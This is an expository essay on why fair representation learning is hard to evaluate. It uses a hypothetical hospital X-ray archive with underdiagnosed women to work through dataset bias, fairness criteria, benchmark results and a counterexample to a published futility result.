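# Why fair representation learning is hard to evaluate under distribution shift: the missing dataset with biased training data and an unbiased test set

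## Fair representation learning and the test it calls for

Fair representation learning (FRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model's internal features to carry no information about a sensitive attribute. These features are the numbers the model computes from an input on the way to a prediction, and a sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that should not influence the prediction. Since 2013 researchers have applied FRL to credit records, census data, hospital readmissions and medical images. Much of its appeal is that a model trained on biased records without access to the sensitive attribute should perform well where the bias is absent. Testing this requires a training set with a known bias and a test set without it, and such pairs are rare.

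Suppose a hospital wants software that detects disease in chest X-rays. It has an archive of old X-rays, each labeled "disease" or "no disease" from the patient's record. The men's labels are correct, but for years the hospital's doctors overlooked disease in women, so a quarter of the women who were ill are labeled "no disease". In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) call this pattern underdiagnosis and attribute it to historic disparities in healthcare or to discriminatory diagnosis policy.

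The usual way to train the software is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): adjust the model until its average error on the training examples is as low as possible, with no fairness constraint. ERM aims at the labels in the archive, wrong ones included. What becomes of the women's missing diagnoses then depends on whether an image reveals the patient's sex. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker write the relation between image and label as a weighted sum over the groups:

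P(label | image) = Σ P(label | image, group) × P(group | image)

When the group can be predicted reliably from the image, one weight is close to 1 and the other close to 0, so the model can learn one rule for men and another for women. Classifiers given only chest X-rays predicted sex with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of about 0.98 on two large public collections. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to blind guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

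Suppose certain image findings mean disease in 60 per cent of patients, men and women alike. In the training data, 60 per cent of men's images with these findings are labelled "disease", but only 45 per cent of women's are, because a quarter of the women's true cases are missing the label. An ERM model that can tell the sexes apart learns both figures, so if it flags everyone above 50 per cent, it flags the men but not the women. A model that could not tell them apart, trained on equal numbers of these images from each sex, would learn 52.5 per cent and flag both.

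FRL tries to build that second model, but even in this toy case the gain is not guaranteed. If the findings mean disease in 55 per cent of patients, the blended figure is about 48 per cent, and the model now misses the man as well. We have to measure whether hiding the patient's sex helps more patients than it harms, which requires knowing who was really ill.

### How the method removes the sensitive attribute

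Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data is the simplest remedy, but it seldom works because other inputs predict the attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these inputs redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. An X-ray also has no separate column for sex that could be deleted.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed changing the features instead. The new representation was meant to "lose any information that can identify" membership of the protected group, "while retaining as much other information as possible". An impartial party would build the representation, and a vendor could then train any classifier on it. The vendor would not need to be trusted to be fair, because predictions based only on the representation cannot contain information that was removed from it. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning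 by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, calls such a representation a "fairness bottleneck".

For images, the common way to get there is to train against an adversary. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, gave an early version. An encoder network turns the input into features R. A predictor network guesses the label Y from R, and an adversary network guesses the sensitive attribute S from the same R. Leaving out an optional term for reconstructing the input, the loss has two parts:

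L = γ · E(Y, R) + β · D(S, R)

E is the predictor's error on the label, so lowering it pushes the encoder to keep information that helps recognise disease. D measures how well the adversary guesses the patient's sex. It is 0 when the adversary always assigns probability 1 to the correct sex, and about −0.69 when half the patients are women and the adversary can do no better than assign each sex a probability of 0.5. The adversary adjusts its parameters to raise D while the encoder adjusts its own to lower it, usually in alternating steps. The weights β and γ set the trade-off between diagnostic accuracy and hiding the patient's sex. The objective needs E because, with D alone, the encoder could give every patient identical features, which would hide sex perfectly but be useless for diagnosis.

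*Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), whose method other researchers chose to test FRL, writes the second part as λ times the mutual information between the features and the bias, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. Nobody can compute that quantity directly for a deep network, so the method estimates it with a second network that predicts the bias from the features. Gradient reversal then flips the sign of the training signal as it passes from this network back to the encoder, so a step that would have made the bias easier to predict makes it harder. In the paper's account of a typical run, the classifier first relies on the bias because the bias is easy to learn, the second network then learns to detect it, and the encoder begins to remove it only after that.

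An adversary's failure to predict the group is only limited evidence that the features no longer encode it, since the adversary may simply be a poor classifier. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained new classifiers on the finished features to see whether they could still recover the group, and concluded that most well-known methods fail to remove it accurately. Recent methods still use adversaries. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) applies one to a model that learns from chest X-rays and text together, and Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026), in *Stride-Net*, combine one with a mask that selects the regions of an X-ray most relevant to the disease label.

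### Measures of fairness and choices of test data

Two fairness measures recur throughout this literature. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, as when software flags 20 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women. Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. For example, among both men and women, the software correctly flags 90 of every 100 ill patients and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 healthy ones.

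Basic FRL enforces demographic parity, because if the features have the same distribution for men and women, so do the predictions. A variant hides the attribute only among people who share a label, so that the features have the same distribution for ill women as for ill men, and for healthy women as for healthy men. Parikh and colleagues show that this yields equalised odds.

Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. They also point out that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. If 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are ill, software that makes no mistakes flags them at different rates and so violates demographic parity. Any software that satisfies it must make mistakes, and by a known bound the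 two groups' error rates must add up to at least 10 percentage points.

In practice, Parikh and colleagues found that hiding the attribute outright on the Dutch dataset, a standard tabular benchmark, cut the gap in positive predictions from 0.30 to 0.01, but AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the equalised-odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The variant that works within each label kept AUC at 0.89 with an equalised-odds gap of 0.03, but most of the gap in positive predictions remained.

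IID ("independent and identically distributed") evaluation tests a model on data from the same distribution as the training data, usually by splitting one dataset at random. The hospital, for example, would shuffle its archive, train on 80 per cent and test on the rest. Rashid and colleagues evaluated *Stride-Net* with an 80/20 split of each of two public X-ray collections, keeping the mix of subgroups the same on both sides. On one of them, CheXpert, accuracy rose from 0.898 for an ERM baseline to 0.903. Their measure of equal opportunity, which compares the lowest true positive rate among racial groups with the highest, rose from 0.480 to 0.803, where 1 would mean equality. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on records like those the model learned from. It doesn't show how the model would do on records with more accurate diagnoses, because any habit of misdiagnosis in the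 training part of a collection is also in the test part.

Distribution shift occurs when a model is tested or used on data from a different distribution than its training data. This would happen if the hospital's software were used at a clinic whose doctors diagnose women as carefully as men.

### Three aims

People who build and test these methods have meant different things by "fair", often without saying what they meant. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, sort the literature by three aims.

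**Equal rates across groups.** Zemel and colleagues devised FRL for this setting, which includes both demographic parity and equalised odds. A designer may give up accuracy to make the rates equal. Test data are easy to obtain. Testing for demographic parity, for example, requires knowing only whom the software flags, not who is ill.

In diagnosis, equal performance across groups has little value if it comes from making the model worse for the better-served patients, an effect known as levelling down. Many medical researchers therefore seek the best performance for each group, and measure each group's accuracy separately on IID test data from a random split of the archive. Jones and colleagues report that benchmark studies of this kind have repeatedly found that fair representation learning (FRL) performs worse than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or other methods for reducing bias.

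One goal of fair representation learning is to train a model on biased data that performs well on unbiased data. Unbiased here roughly means that a patient's sex adds no information about the label beyond what the signs of disease already provide. Kim and colleagues state this goal as their objective. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) generalize it into a definition of the fairest model, which is the one that would classify best on a dataset, possibly hypothetical, that is free of every unfair influence.

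Only the last aim needs the missing dataset. Researchers can define this aim with a hypothetical dataset, but they need a real one to score software against it. The hospital in the example should have this aim because it wants software that finds the women its doctors overlooked. It can use its archive to check whether the software flags men and women at equal rates, and how often the results match the old records for each sex. But flag rates don't reflect who was ill, and the old records count a woman as healthy if the doctors missed her disease.

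Jones and colleagues note that FRL methods built to equalise rates have since been used in work on IID performance and on distribution shift, with mixed results. A report that such a method "improves fairness" may therefore rest on any of three different tests.

### The argument about the missing dataset

Jones and colleagues end their paper with a short explanation of why the test for the last aim is so hard to run on real data. Step by step, it comes to this:

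1. FRL can improve performance over ERM only if the test data lack a bias that the training data have.
2. A proper test of FRL therefore needs a biased training set and an unbiased test set.
3. Researchers seldom know the bias in real data.
4. Whoever had unbiased data could train on it, and would not need FRL.

They conclude that real data suitable for the test are "tough to find", and that fairness methods will remain hard to evaluate properly until researchers understand real-world bias better.

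The opening premise rests on a proof, and the intuition is that removing information from a model cannot improve its accuracy unless that information was misleading and stops holding at test time. In the hospital's archive, the patient's sex helps predict the recorded label because the records understate disease in women. Software that ignores sex loses that advantage and can make up for it only on more accurate records.

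The premise that the bias is unknown makes the pair of datasets hard to recognise. The hospital does not know that a quarter of its ill women are not recorded as ill. If it did, it would also want to find out which women they were. The remaining premise applies once someone discovers the bias. Suppose the hospital pays a panel of specialists to re-examine several thousand of the women and correct their labels. It then has an unbiased test set, but it also has several thousand correct labels on which it could train ordinary software by ERM.

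## What makes a dataset biased or unbiased

In everyday speech, a biased dataset is one that gets some group of people wrong. Jones and colleagues use a narrower definition, which concerns only whether the sensitive attribute helps to predict the label. They divide the input into X_Z, the features that the condition itself causes, and X_A, the features that the sensitive attribute causes. In their example, software classifies photographs of skin lesions and the sensitive attribute is self-reported race. X_Z is the part of the photograph that shows the lesion, and X_A is the pigmentation of the skin. With Y for the label, a distribution is unbiased when

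P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of the label for someone who sees only the lesion, and the right side is the probability for someone who also sees the color of the skin. When the two are always equal, pigmentation adds no information about the label beyond what the lesion shows. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ X_A | X_Z, read as "Y is independent of X_A given X_Z". If 30 per cent of lesions with a certain ragged border are labeled "malignant" on both light and dark skin, pigmentation does not help predict the label. If the figures are 30 per cent on light skin and 20 per cent on dark, a model that uses pigmentation will match the labels better than one that ignores it, and the data are biased.

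The hospital's archive fails this test because the same findings are labelled "disease" in 60 per cent of men but only 45 per cent of women.

The archive could pass this test and still have incorrect labels. If the doctors had also overlooked a quarter of the ill men, the figure would be 45 per cent for both sexes, and the archive would count as unbiased even though a quarter of all cases were missing. The hospital therefore needs accurate labels as well as unbiased ones. The definition also does not cover the faults of particular models. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) separates dataset bias, which even a perfect model of the data would reproduce, from algorithmic bias, which a badly trained model can show even on unbiased data.

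### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Z is the patient's true condition and A is the sensitive attribute. Nobody observes Z directly, and the label Y is a record of it that may be wrong. Jones and colleagues derive three basic ways in which X_A can become informative about Y, and illustrate each with chest X-rays, using the patient's sex as the sensitive attribute. In the conditions below, a and a* are two groups, here men and women.

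A prevalence disparity means that the condition is more common in one group than in the other, so P(Z | a) ≠ P(Z | a*). In the dataset, a larger share of men than of women may be ill because of physiology, demography or past inequalities in healthcare.

With a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different across groups: P(X_Z | Z, a) ≠ P(X_Z | Z, a*). If doctors systematically diagnose women later, for example, the disease will look more severe on women's X-rays. The features that show the disease then also contain information about the patient's sex, which makes it hard to separate X_Z from X_A.

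An annotation disparity arises when people with the same condition get different labels depending on their group, so P(Y | Z, a) ≠ P(Y | Z, a*). The archive's missing diagnoses are an example.

An invented example shows how each kind of bias changes the data. Suppose a faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 40 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy people, and 30 per cent of each sex are ill. Among 1,000 men, 120 ill and 70 healthy men have the shadow, so 63 per cent of the men with the shadow are ill. The table shows the effect of changing one fact about the women at a time.

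| Disparity | What is different for women | Men's shadows labelled "disease" | Women's shadows labelled "disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 63% | 63% |
| Prevalence | 20% are ill, not 30% | 63% | 50% |
| Presentation | Late diagnosis: only 10% of ill women have a shadow that is still faint | 63% | 30% |
| Annotation | A quarter of ill women have the label "no disease" | 63% | 47% |

In the last three rows, a model that can tell the sexes apart will learn to read the same shadow differently in men and women. Whether it should do so varies from row to row. In the prevalence row, 50 per cent is the true figure for the women in the data. In the annotation row the true figure is 63 per cent, and a model that learns 47 per cent has learned the doctors' mistake. (The prevalence disparity matters only because the shadow leaves room for doubt. If it appeared in every ill person and no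 healthy one, the patient's sex would add nothing.)

### Label bias and selection bias

Other researchers classify bias by the process that caused it. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the two most familiar processes.

Label bias occurs when recorded labels differ systematically, by group, from the labels people should have. Their example is an American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. Because less money had historically gone to Black patients with the same needs, the cost understated how ill they were. In the model of Favier and colleagues, each label has some chance of flipping, and that chance depends only on the true label and the group. Among patients with the same features,

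recorded rate = P(not flipped | ill, group) × true rate + P(flipped | healthy, group) × (1 − true rate)

For the women in the archive this is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.40, which gives the 45 per cent.

Selection bias occurs when the way people enter a dataset misrepresents the groups. The example here is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax administration's system falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud and hit people without Dutch nationality disproportionately. The data behind it relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same offence. In the formal model, each record has a chance of staying in the dataset that again depends only on the true label and the group. Selection then multiplies the odds of the label:

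recorded odds = true odds × P(kept | ill, group) / P(kept | healthy, group)

Suppose the hospital labelled every woman correctly, but half of the ill women moved to a specialist centre and took their X-rays with them. Among women with the findings, the share who are ill falls from 60 in 100 to 30 in 70, or 43 per cent. Missed diagnoses produced almost the same figure, but a panel of specialists could correct those by rereading the archive. Rereading the archive would not help here, because the missing women's X-rays are no longer in it.

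Label bias that affects one group more than another is an annotation disparity. Selection bias in this formal sense changes how common the condition is in each group, so it can create a prevalence disparity. Neither process can create a presentation disparity in this model, because the chance of flipping a label or losing a record does not depend on the image. In practice, selection can create a presentation disparity, for example when a collection includes women only once their disease is advanced. Jones and colleagues show in *No Fair Lunch* how selection can lead to any of the three disparities. The model of label bias is also idealised, because doctors who overlook disease in women presumably miss faint disease more often than obvious disease. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not fit real data perfectly.

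### The fair world, and whether groups are alike

The true rates and true odds in these formulas belong to an unobserved distribution. Favier and colleagues call it the fair world and treat the observed data as a distorted record of it. A good method would use the observed data to learn a model that is accurate in the fair world. Fairness is then a kind of accuracy, as in Jones and Glocker's definition of the fairest model.

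The researcher chooses a fairness criterion and assumes that it holds in the fair world. Favier and colleagues study two criteria. Under Y ⊥ A, the label is equally common in every group. Under Y ⊥ A | X, people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the label, whatever their group. For example, two job candidates with the same experience are equally likely to be hired, even if one group has more experience on average.

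The condition Y ⊥ A | X resembles the definition of an unbiased distribution, but it conditions on the whole input instead of on X_Z alone. This works well for a table with one column for sex and others for qualifications. With chest X-rays, even very biased labels can come close to satisfying the condition. The image already reveals the patient's sex, so being told the sex adds almost no information about the label, however badly the doctors labelled the women. Splitting the image into X_Z and X_A and conditioning only on X_Z avoids this problem.

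The idea of an unseen distribution behind the data is older. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish a "construct space", which holds the qualities a decision ought to rest on, from an "observed space", which holds what people manage to measure. A college might care about an applicant's perseverance, for example, but have only a survey score for it. Because nobody can inspect the construct space, anyone who wants to guarantee fairness has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions:

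- "What you see is what you get": the measurements reflect the underlying qualities closely enough to compare people by them.
- "We're all equal": in the construct space, all groups look essentially the same.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) puts them compactly. If Y′ is the true outcome, trusting the data means Y′ = Y, and assuming that groups are alike means Y′ ⊥ A. When the records show a gap between groups, both cannot hold. (The names can mislead. Favier and colleagues use "We're All Equal" for Y ⊥ A | X, while the assumption that groups are alike is closer to their other criterion, Y ⊥ A.)

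Suppose the archive records disease in 30 per cent of men and 22.5 per cent of women. Someone who trusts the data concludes that women get the disease less often, while someone who assumes that men and women get it at the same rate concludes that the doctors missed a quarter of the ill women.

Trusting the archive and assuming that groups are alike can both be wrong. Friedler and colleagues point out that measurement can distort a real difference between groups. If 24 per cent of women were ill and doctors missed a quarter of them, the archive would show 18 per cent. Trusting the archive would leave the missed women undiagnosed, while raising the women's rate to match the men's 30 per cent would label healthy women as ill. Assuming that groups are alike makes it possible to proceed without knowing the true rates, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the assumption is true.

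A second reading of "we're all equal" is that the groups may differ, but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not. A college might take this view of a gap in test scores caused by differences in the quality of applicants' schools. Better measurement could prove the first reading false but not the second, because the second is a policy.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) argues that even perfectly accurate labels may record the wrong outcome. The discussion so far leaves out this problem because it treats correct labels as the goal.

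In the 1990s, researchers including Rich Caruana trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. A neural network did well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another model, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was probably because doctors treated asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care, and more of them survived. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home asthmatics who needed intensive care.

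The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, but the records showed who died under the care they actually received. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It differs from label bias, in which the record misstates what happened, because there is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. It also differs from using cost as a stand-in for need, where choosing a better label would help. Here no hospital could collect the ideal label without withholding special treatment from asthmatics.

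The hospital's panel of specialists might therefore correct every label and still not produce the test set the hospital needs. If the software is meant to detect disease visible on the X-ray, careful rereading may be enough. But if it is meant to decide who needs a bed, and the labels record who later died, then the labels reflect any difference in how doctors treated men and women, even if every label is correct.

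Tal takes the remedy from the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory has. Each laboratory estimates how far its clock departs from that ideal and reports the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers of medical software to report accuracy in the same way, relative to the outcome doctors actually care about and with a margin of error. That is a sensible aim, but hospitals will find it harder to meet because few have a theory of their doctors' errors comparable to physicists' detailed theory of how clocks go wrong.

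### Hard cases

A dataset can be biased by the definition even when nothing is wrong with it, for example when a disease is more common in one sex for biological reasons and every label is correct. In the table's prevalence row, 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are ill. Among patients with the faint shadow, 63 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women have the disease. A model that could not see the patient's sex, trained on equal numbers of men and women, would learn 57 per cent for everyone with the shadow, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. *No Fair Lunch* gives the real example of Alzheimer's disease, for which age is a recognised risk factor. Jones and colleagues warn that training a model to ignore age would make the model worse.

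For such a disease, the hospital wants a test set that keeps the difference between the sexes. That test set is not an unbiased distribution, even though it is free of unfair influences. Jones and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming throughout their paper that the disparities are spurious, and say that in practice a domain expert would have to judge each one.

The other two disparities can be harmless as well. *No Fair Lunch* pairs a fair and an unfair example of each:

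| Disparity | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics changes how common a disease appears in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease than others |
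| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they tell osteoporosis from similar diseases | A language model extracts labels from radiology reports, and does so less accurately in Spanish than in English |

A balanced test set can still be biased. If the hospital picked 500 men and 500 women with the same findings from its archive, the groups would be equal in size, but 60 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women would still have the label "disease". An unbiased test set, in turn, need not be balanced. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025) describes a form of selection in which a dataset loses members of one group at random, so the group shrinks but those who remain still represent it accurately. A test set of 900 men and 100 women can therefore be unbiased, although the results for the women will be less certain.

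Equalising the labels can introduce bias. Legast and colleagues use a dataset of 649 Portuguese students, in which about 87 per cent of girls and 81 per cent of boys passed a course. To balance it, they removed 117 randomly chosen girls who had passed, which left 266 students of each sex with identical pass rates. They use both versions to represent a fair world. But if the girls' higher pass rate was genuine, the balanced version has selection bias, because girls who passed were more likely to be left out. If the higher rate came from generous marking, the original has label bias, and removing students does not correct the marks of those who remain.

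A dataset can be unbiased for one attribute and biased for another. Suppose the doctors who labelled an archive of images diagnosed women as carefully as men, but overlooked a quarter of the ill patients over 60. If 60 per cent of patients with certain findings are ill at any age, the doctors will have diagnosed 60 per cent of the younger patients with those findings and 45 per cent of the older ones. If half of the men and half of the women are over 60, the figure is 52.5 per cent for each sex. The archive is then biased for age but unbiased for sex, as long as the rest of the image gives no clue to age. If instead 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men are over 60, the figures are 48 per cent for women and 57 per cent for men, so the archive is also biased for sex, even though the doctors diagnosed both sexes with equal care.

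Whether a dataset is biased depends on the task as much as on the attribute. Doctors who overlook pneumonia in women may still record women's broken ribs accurately, so the same X-ray dataset can be biased by sex for pneumonia but not for broken ribs. A claim that a dataset is unbiased is therefore incomplete unless it names both the task and the attribute.

### Deciding which differences are spurious

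*No Fair Lunch* offers a rule of thumb for telling fair disparities from unfair ones. A disparity is probably unfair if it would disappear when the software was used in an unbiased setting. Jones and colleagues call this guide simplistic, and it is somewhat circular, since applying it requires already knowing what "unbiased" means. Predicting whether the disparity will persist at the next clinic is not enough, because if the doctors there also overlook disease in women, it will persist without being any fairer.

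The paper therefore adds two questions: whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference, and whether a medical ethicist would consider it appropriate to use the sensitive information. Medical research can settle the first question but not the second, even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) cites earlier work arguing that the fairness of a distribution of outcomes depends partly on what caused the inequality. The purpose of a prediction matters too. Suppose lung disease is more common among the men of a mining town because the mines hired only men. A radiologist reading a man's X-ray has good reason to take that into account, but this doesn't settle whether an insurer may charge him more for it, even though the data, the attribute and the cause are the same.

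The word "unbiased" arguably hides a researcher's decision about which differences between groups ought to exist, because it sounds like the result of a measurement. Legast and colleagues, for example, use datasets in which the groups have nearly equal rates of good outcomes as stand-ins for a fair world, which amounts to assuming that the groups are alike. They say openly that they do not address what should count as fair, but a reader who sees only "unbiased test set" in a table of results will not know that.

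*No Fair Lunch* replies that nobody can avoid the choice. Every method for reducing bias rests on assumptions about which differences to keep, whether or not its developers state them, so Jones and colleagues recommend stating them at the start. A hospital that uses no such method, and trains and tests ordinary software on its archive, has still chosen to trust the archive. Stating them answers the objection only if the statement is specific. A reader learns very little from "We tested on unbiased data." The hospital could instead write that it treats the gap in recorded pneumonia between men and women as missed diagnoses because specialists reread the X-rays and found the missing cases. A doctor who thinks part of the gap is biological would then know which claim to dispute and what evidence to ask for.

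## Why a random split of biased data cannot show that the method works

The hospital can already test its software with a random split of its archive. It can train one model with FRL and one with ERM on most of the records, then count how often each model's predictions match the held-back labels. Jones and colleagues argue that FRL cannot outperform ERM on this test, however well it is implemented.

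In the example, the doctors labelled the findings "disease" in 60 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women. If half of these patients are women, the ERM model, which flags only the men, agrees with 60 per cent of the men's labels and 55 per cent of the women's, or 57.5 per cent overall. The sex-blind model, which flags everyone, agrees with 52.5 per cent. It scores lower even though it is the only one that flags the women, 60 per cent of whom are ill.

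### The futility result

Jones and colleagues turn this into a general claim. Zemel and colleagues had set FRL the aim of removing information about the group while keeping all other information, and Jones and colleagues state each half of that aim as a condition. Let A be the patient's sex, Y the label, and R the features a model computes from the image. I(A; R) is the mutual information between sex and features, which is zero when the features contain no information about sex.

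FRL is *effective* if it removes information about sex that ERM would have kept from the same training data:

I_train(A; R_ERM) > I_train(A; R_FRL) = 0

FRL is *harmless* if its features contain as much information about the test labels as the whole image does. The image again consists of X_Z, the signs of disease, and X_A, the features of sex:

I_test(Y; R_FRL) = I_test(Y; X_Z, X_A)

They argue that fair representation learning (FRL) can be effective only when the training data is biased. They assume that a properly trained ERM model uses only the input features it needs to predict the label. In unbiased data, it needs only the signs of disease, so it already ignores features that indicate sex and FRL has nothing to remove.

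Harmlessness requires unbiased test data. The information in the whole image splits into two parts:

I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z)

The last term is the information about the label that the features of sex add once the signs of disease are known, and it is zero exactly when the data are unbiased. According to a lemma in the paper, fair features can depend only on X_Z. Nothing computed from X_Z can contain more information about the label than X_Z itself, so fair features contain less of it than the whole image does unless the last term is zero.

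A random split gives the training and test data the same distribution, so either both are biased or neither is. FRL therefore cannot be both effective and harmless in an IID evaluation, which Jones and colleagues call futility. In a biased archive, FRL removes information about the patient's sex, which makes the model's predictions match the labels less well. FRL would do no harm in an unbiased archive, but it would have nothing to remove.

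### A counterexample

The lemma that fair features depend only on X_Z is false as stated. The following counterexample is not in the paper. Let Z be whether a patient is ill and A whether the patient is a woman, each with probability 1/2 and independent of the other. The label is correct, so Y = Z. Suppose a patch of the X-ray is one unit denser if the patient is ill, and another unit denser if the patient is a woman, because breast tissue lies over it, so X_Z = Z + A. Another part of the image shows the patient's sex directly, so X_A = A.

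| Patient | Z | A | X_Z = Z + A | X_A = A | X_Z − X_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ill man | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ill woman | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A density of 1 could mean a healthy woman or an ill man. We can tell which if we know the person's sex, so the data are biased under the definition. The representation X_Z − X_A uses X_A, but it equals Z, which is independent of sex and predicts every label correctly.

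The example also contradicts the futility result itself. An ERM model that keeps both parts of the image has features that reveal the patient's sex, so an FRL model that computes X_Z − X_A is effective. It is also harmless, even when the training and test data have the same distribution.

The mistake in the proof is the inference that features computed from X_A must depend on sex because X_A does. A model may need information about a patient's sex to subtract its effect from the rest of the image. A model that used only the density would have to treat densities of 0 and 2 alike to make its features independent of sex. Half of the patients in that combined group are ill, as are half of the patients with a density of 1, so the features would be useless for diagnosis.

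Such an exact cancellation need not be a coincidence, because adversarial training rewards an encoder for finding features in which the effect of sex cancels out. Proofs based on causal diagrams often assume that such cancellations do not occur, but that assumption is hard to justify here.

The claim that effectiveness requires biased training data has a gap too. Suppose 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are ill, and a certain sign appears on the X-ray of every ill patient and no healthy one. Once the sign is known, sex gives no further information about illness, so the data are unbiased. The features ERM learns still indicate who is ill, which is slight evidence of sex because illness is more common in men. FRL would have to remove that evidence and would lose correct diagnoses as a result.

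### What survives

A simpler argument still shows that FRL cannot outperform the best unconstrained predictor on IID data. With unlimited training data, that predictor outputs P(Y | X), the true probability of the label given the image. No other function of the image has a lower average error on new data from the same distribution. A model trained by FRL is also a function of the image, so it can at best match this predictor, as in the coin example. The argument does not require splitting the image into X_Z and X_A, and it applies to any constraint on the model.

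The limit applies to the average over all patients. If the image reveals the patient's sex, the limit also holds for men and women separately, because the best predictor then does as well as possible for each group. If it doesn't, a constraint could help one group at the other's expense.

On the hospital's archive, FRL cannot even match a model trained without it. Suppose the archive records disease in 30 per cent of men and 22.5 per cent of women, and the images reveal sex. Fair features have the same distribution in men and women. If they also kept everything in the image that helps to predict the label, men and women with the same features would have the same rate of recorded disease, since otherwise the sex visible in the image would still help to predict it. Both sexes would then have the same overall rate. The archive's rates differ, so the fair features must have lost some information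 about the recorded label.

This argument is not in the paper either, but Jones and colleagues cite a similar result by Zhao and Gordon that relates the loss to the difference in rates. The argument applies whether the recorded rates differ because more men are ill or because doctors overlook disease in women. It does not apply when the rates are equal and only the appearance of the disease differs, as with the coins.

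A lower score for FRL on the held-back records is therefore not evidence that FRL has failed the hospital's patients. The score would fall whether FRL had made the software worse or had helped it find the women the doctors missed.

### Models trained on too little data

The limit assumes that the ERM model has learned all it can from the data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is underfitted, or trained on too few examples, may rely on sex even when sex does not help to predict the label. FRL might then improve performance on IID data by ruling out models that use sex. It would act as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

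Suppose the doctors diagnose everyone correctly and 60 per cent of patients with certain findings are ill, but the training data include 1,000 men with these findings and only ten women. There is about a one in six chance that fewer than five of the ten women will be ill. If that happens, a model that learns a separate rate for women will not flag them. A model that is not given patients' sex pools the women with the men and flags both.

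Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much now that researchers train large networks to convergence on large datasets. But medical datasets are often small. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared methods on ten medical imaging datasets, five with fewer than 600 images or scans. It found no significant advantage for any fairness method, but it ranked the methods across all the datasets together, so it could have missed an advantage limited to the small ones.

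### What the benchmarks found

Jones and colleagues suggest that the futility result explains a series of disappointing benchmarks. The earliest, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020), used hospital and insurance records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. It covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute. The databases ranged from 26,170 patients to more than 8 million, and the test set was a random 10 per cent of each.

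Their method penalised the model for violating demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates across groups. Performance within groups fell in almost all cases. With few exceptions, raising the penalty for violating equalised odds or equal opportunity steadily lowered performance for every group. The penalty for violating demographic parity had more varied effects and sometimes improved performance.

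In one such case, the penalty raised the AUC for predicting readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Black patients were the smallest racial group in that database, with 7,813 patients, of whom about 450 returned to hospital within 30 days. A random tenth of the data would contain only about 45 of them. The gain may come from regularisation, but with so few readmissions it could also be chance.

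*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) benchmarked nine methods on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large public collections of chest X-rays. Its main baseline was balanced ERM, which trains the model on equally many images from each group. No method significantly outperformed this baseline for the worst-off group. An adversary and two other penalties equalised error rates between ethnic groups when given enough weight, but only with a large drop in AUC.

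The test labels in that study were doubtful. A radiologist reread 1,200 reports that an automatic labeller had marked "No Finding" and agreed with the label in only 64.1 per cent of cases. The labels' accuracy differed significantly between age groups, though not between sexes or ethnic groups.

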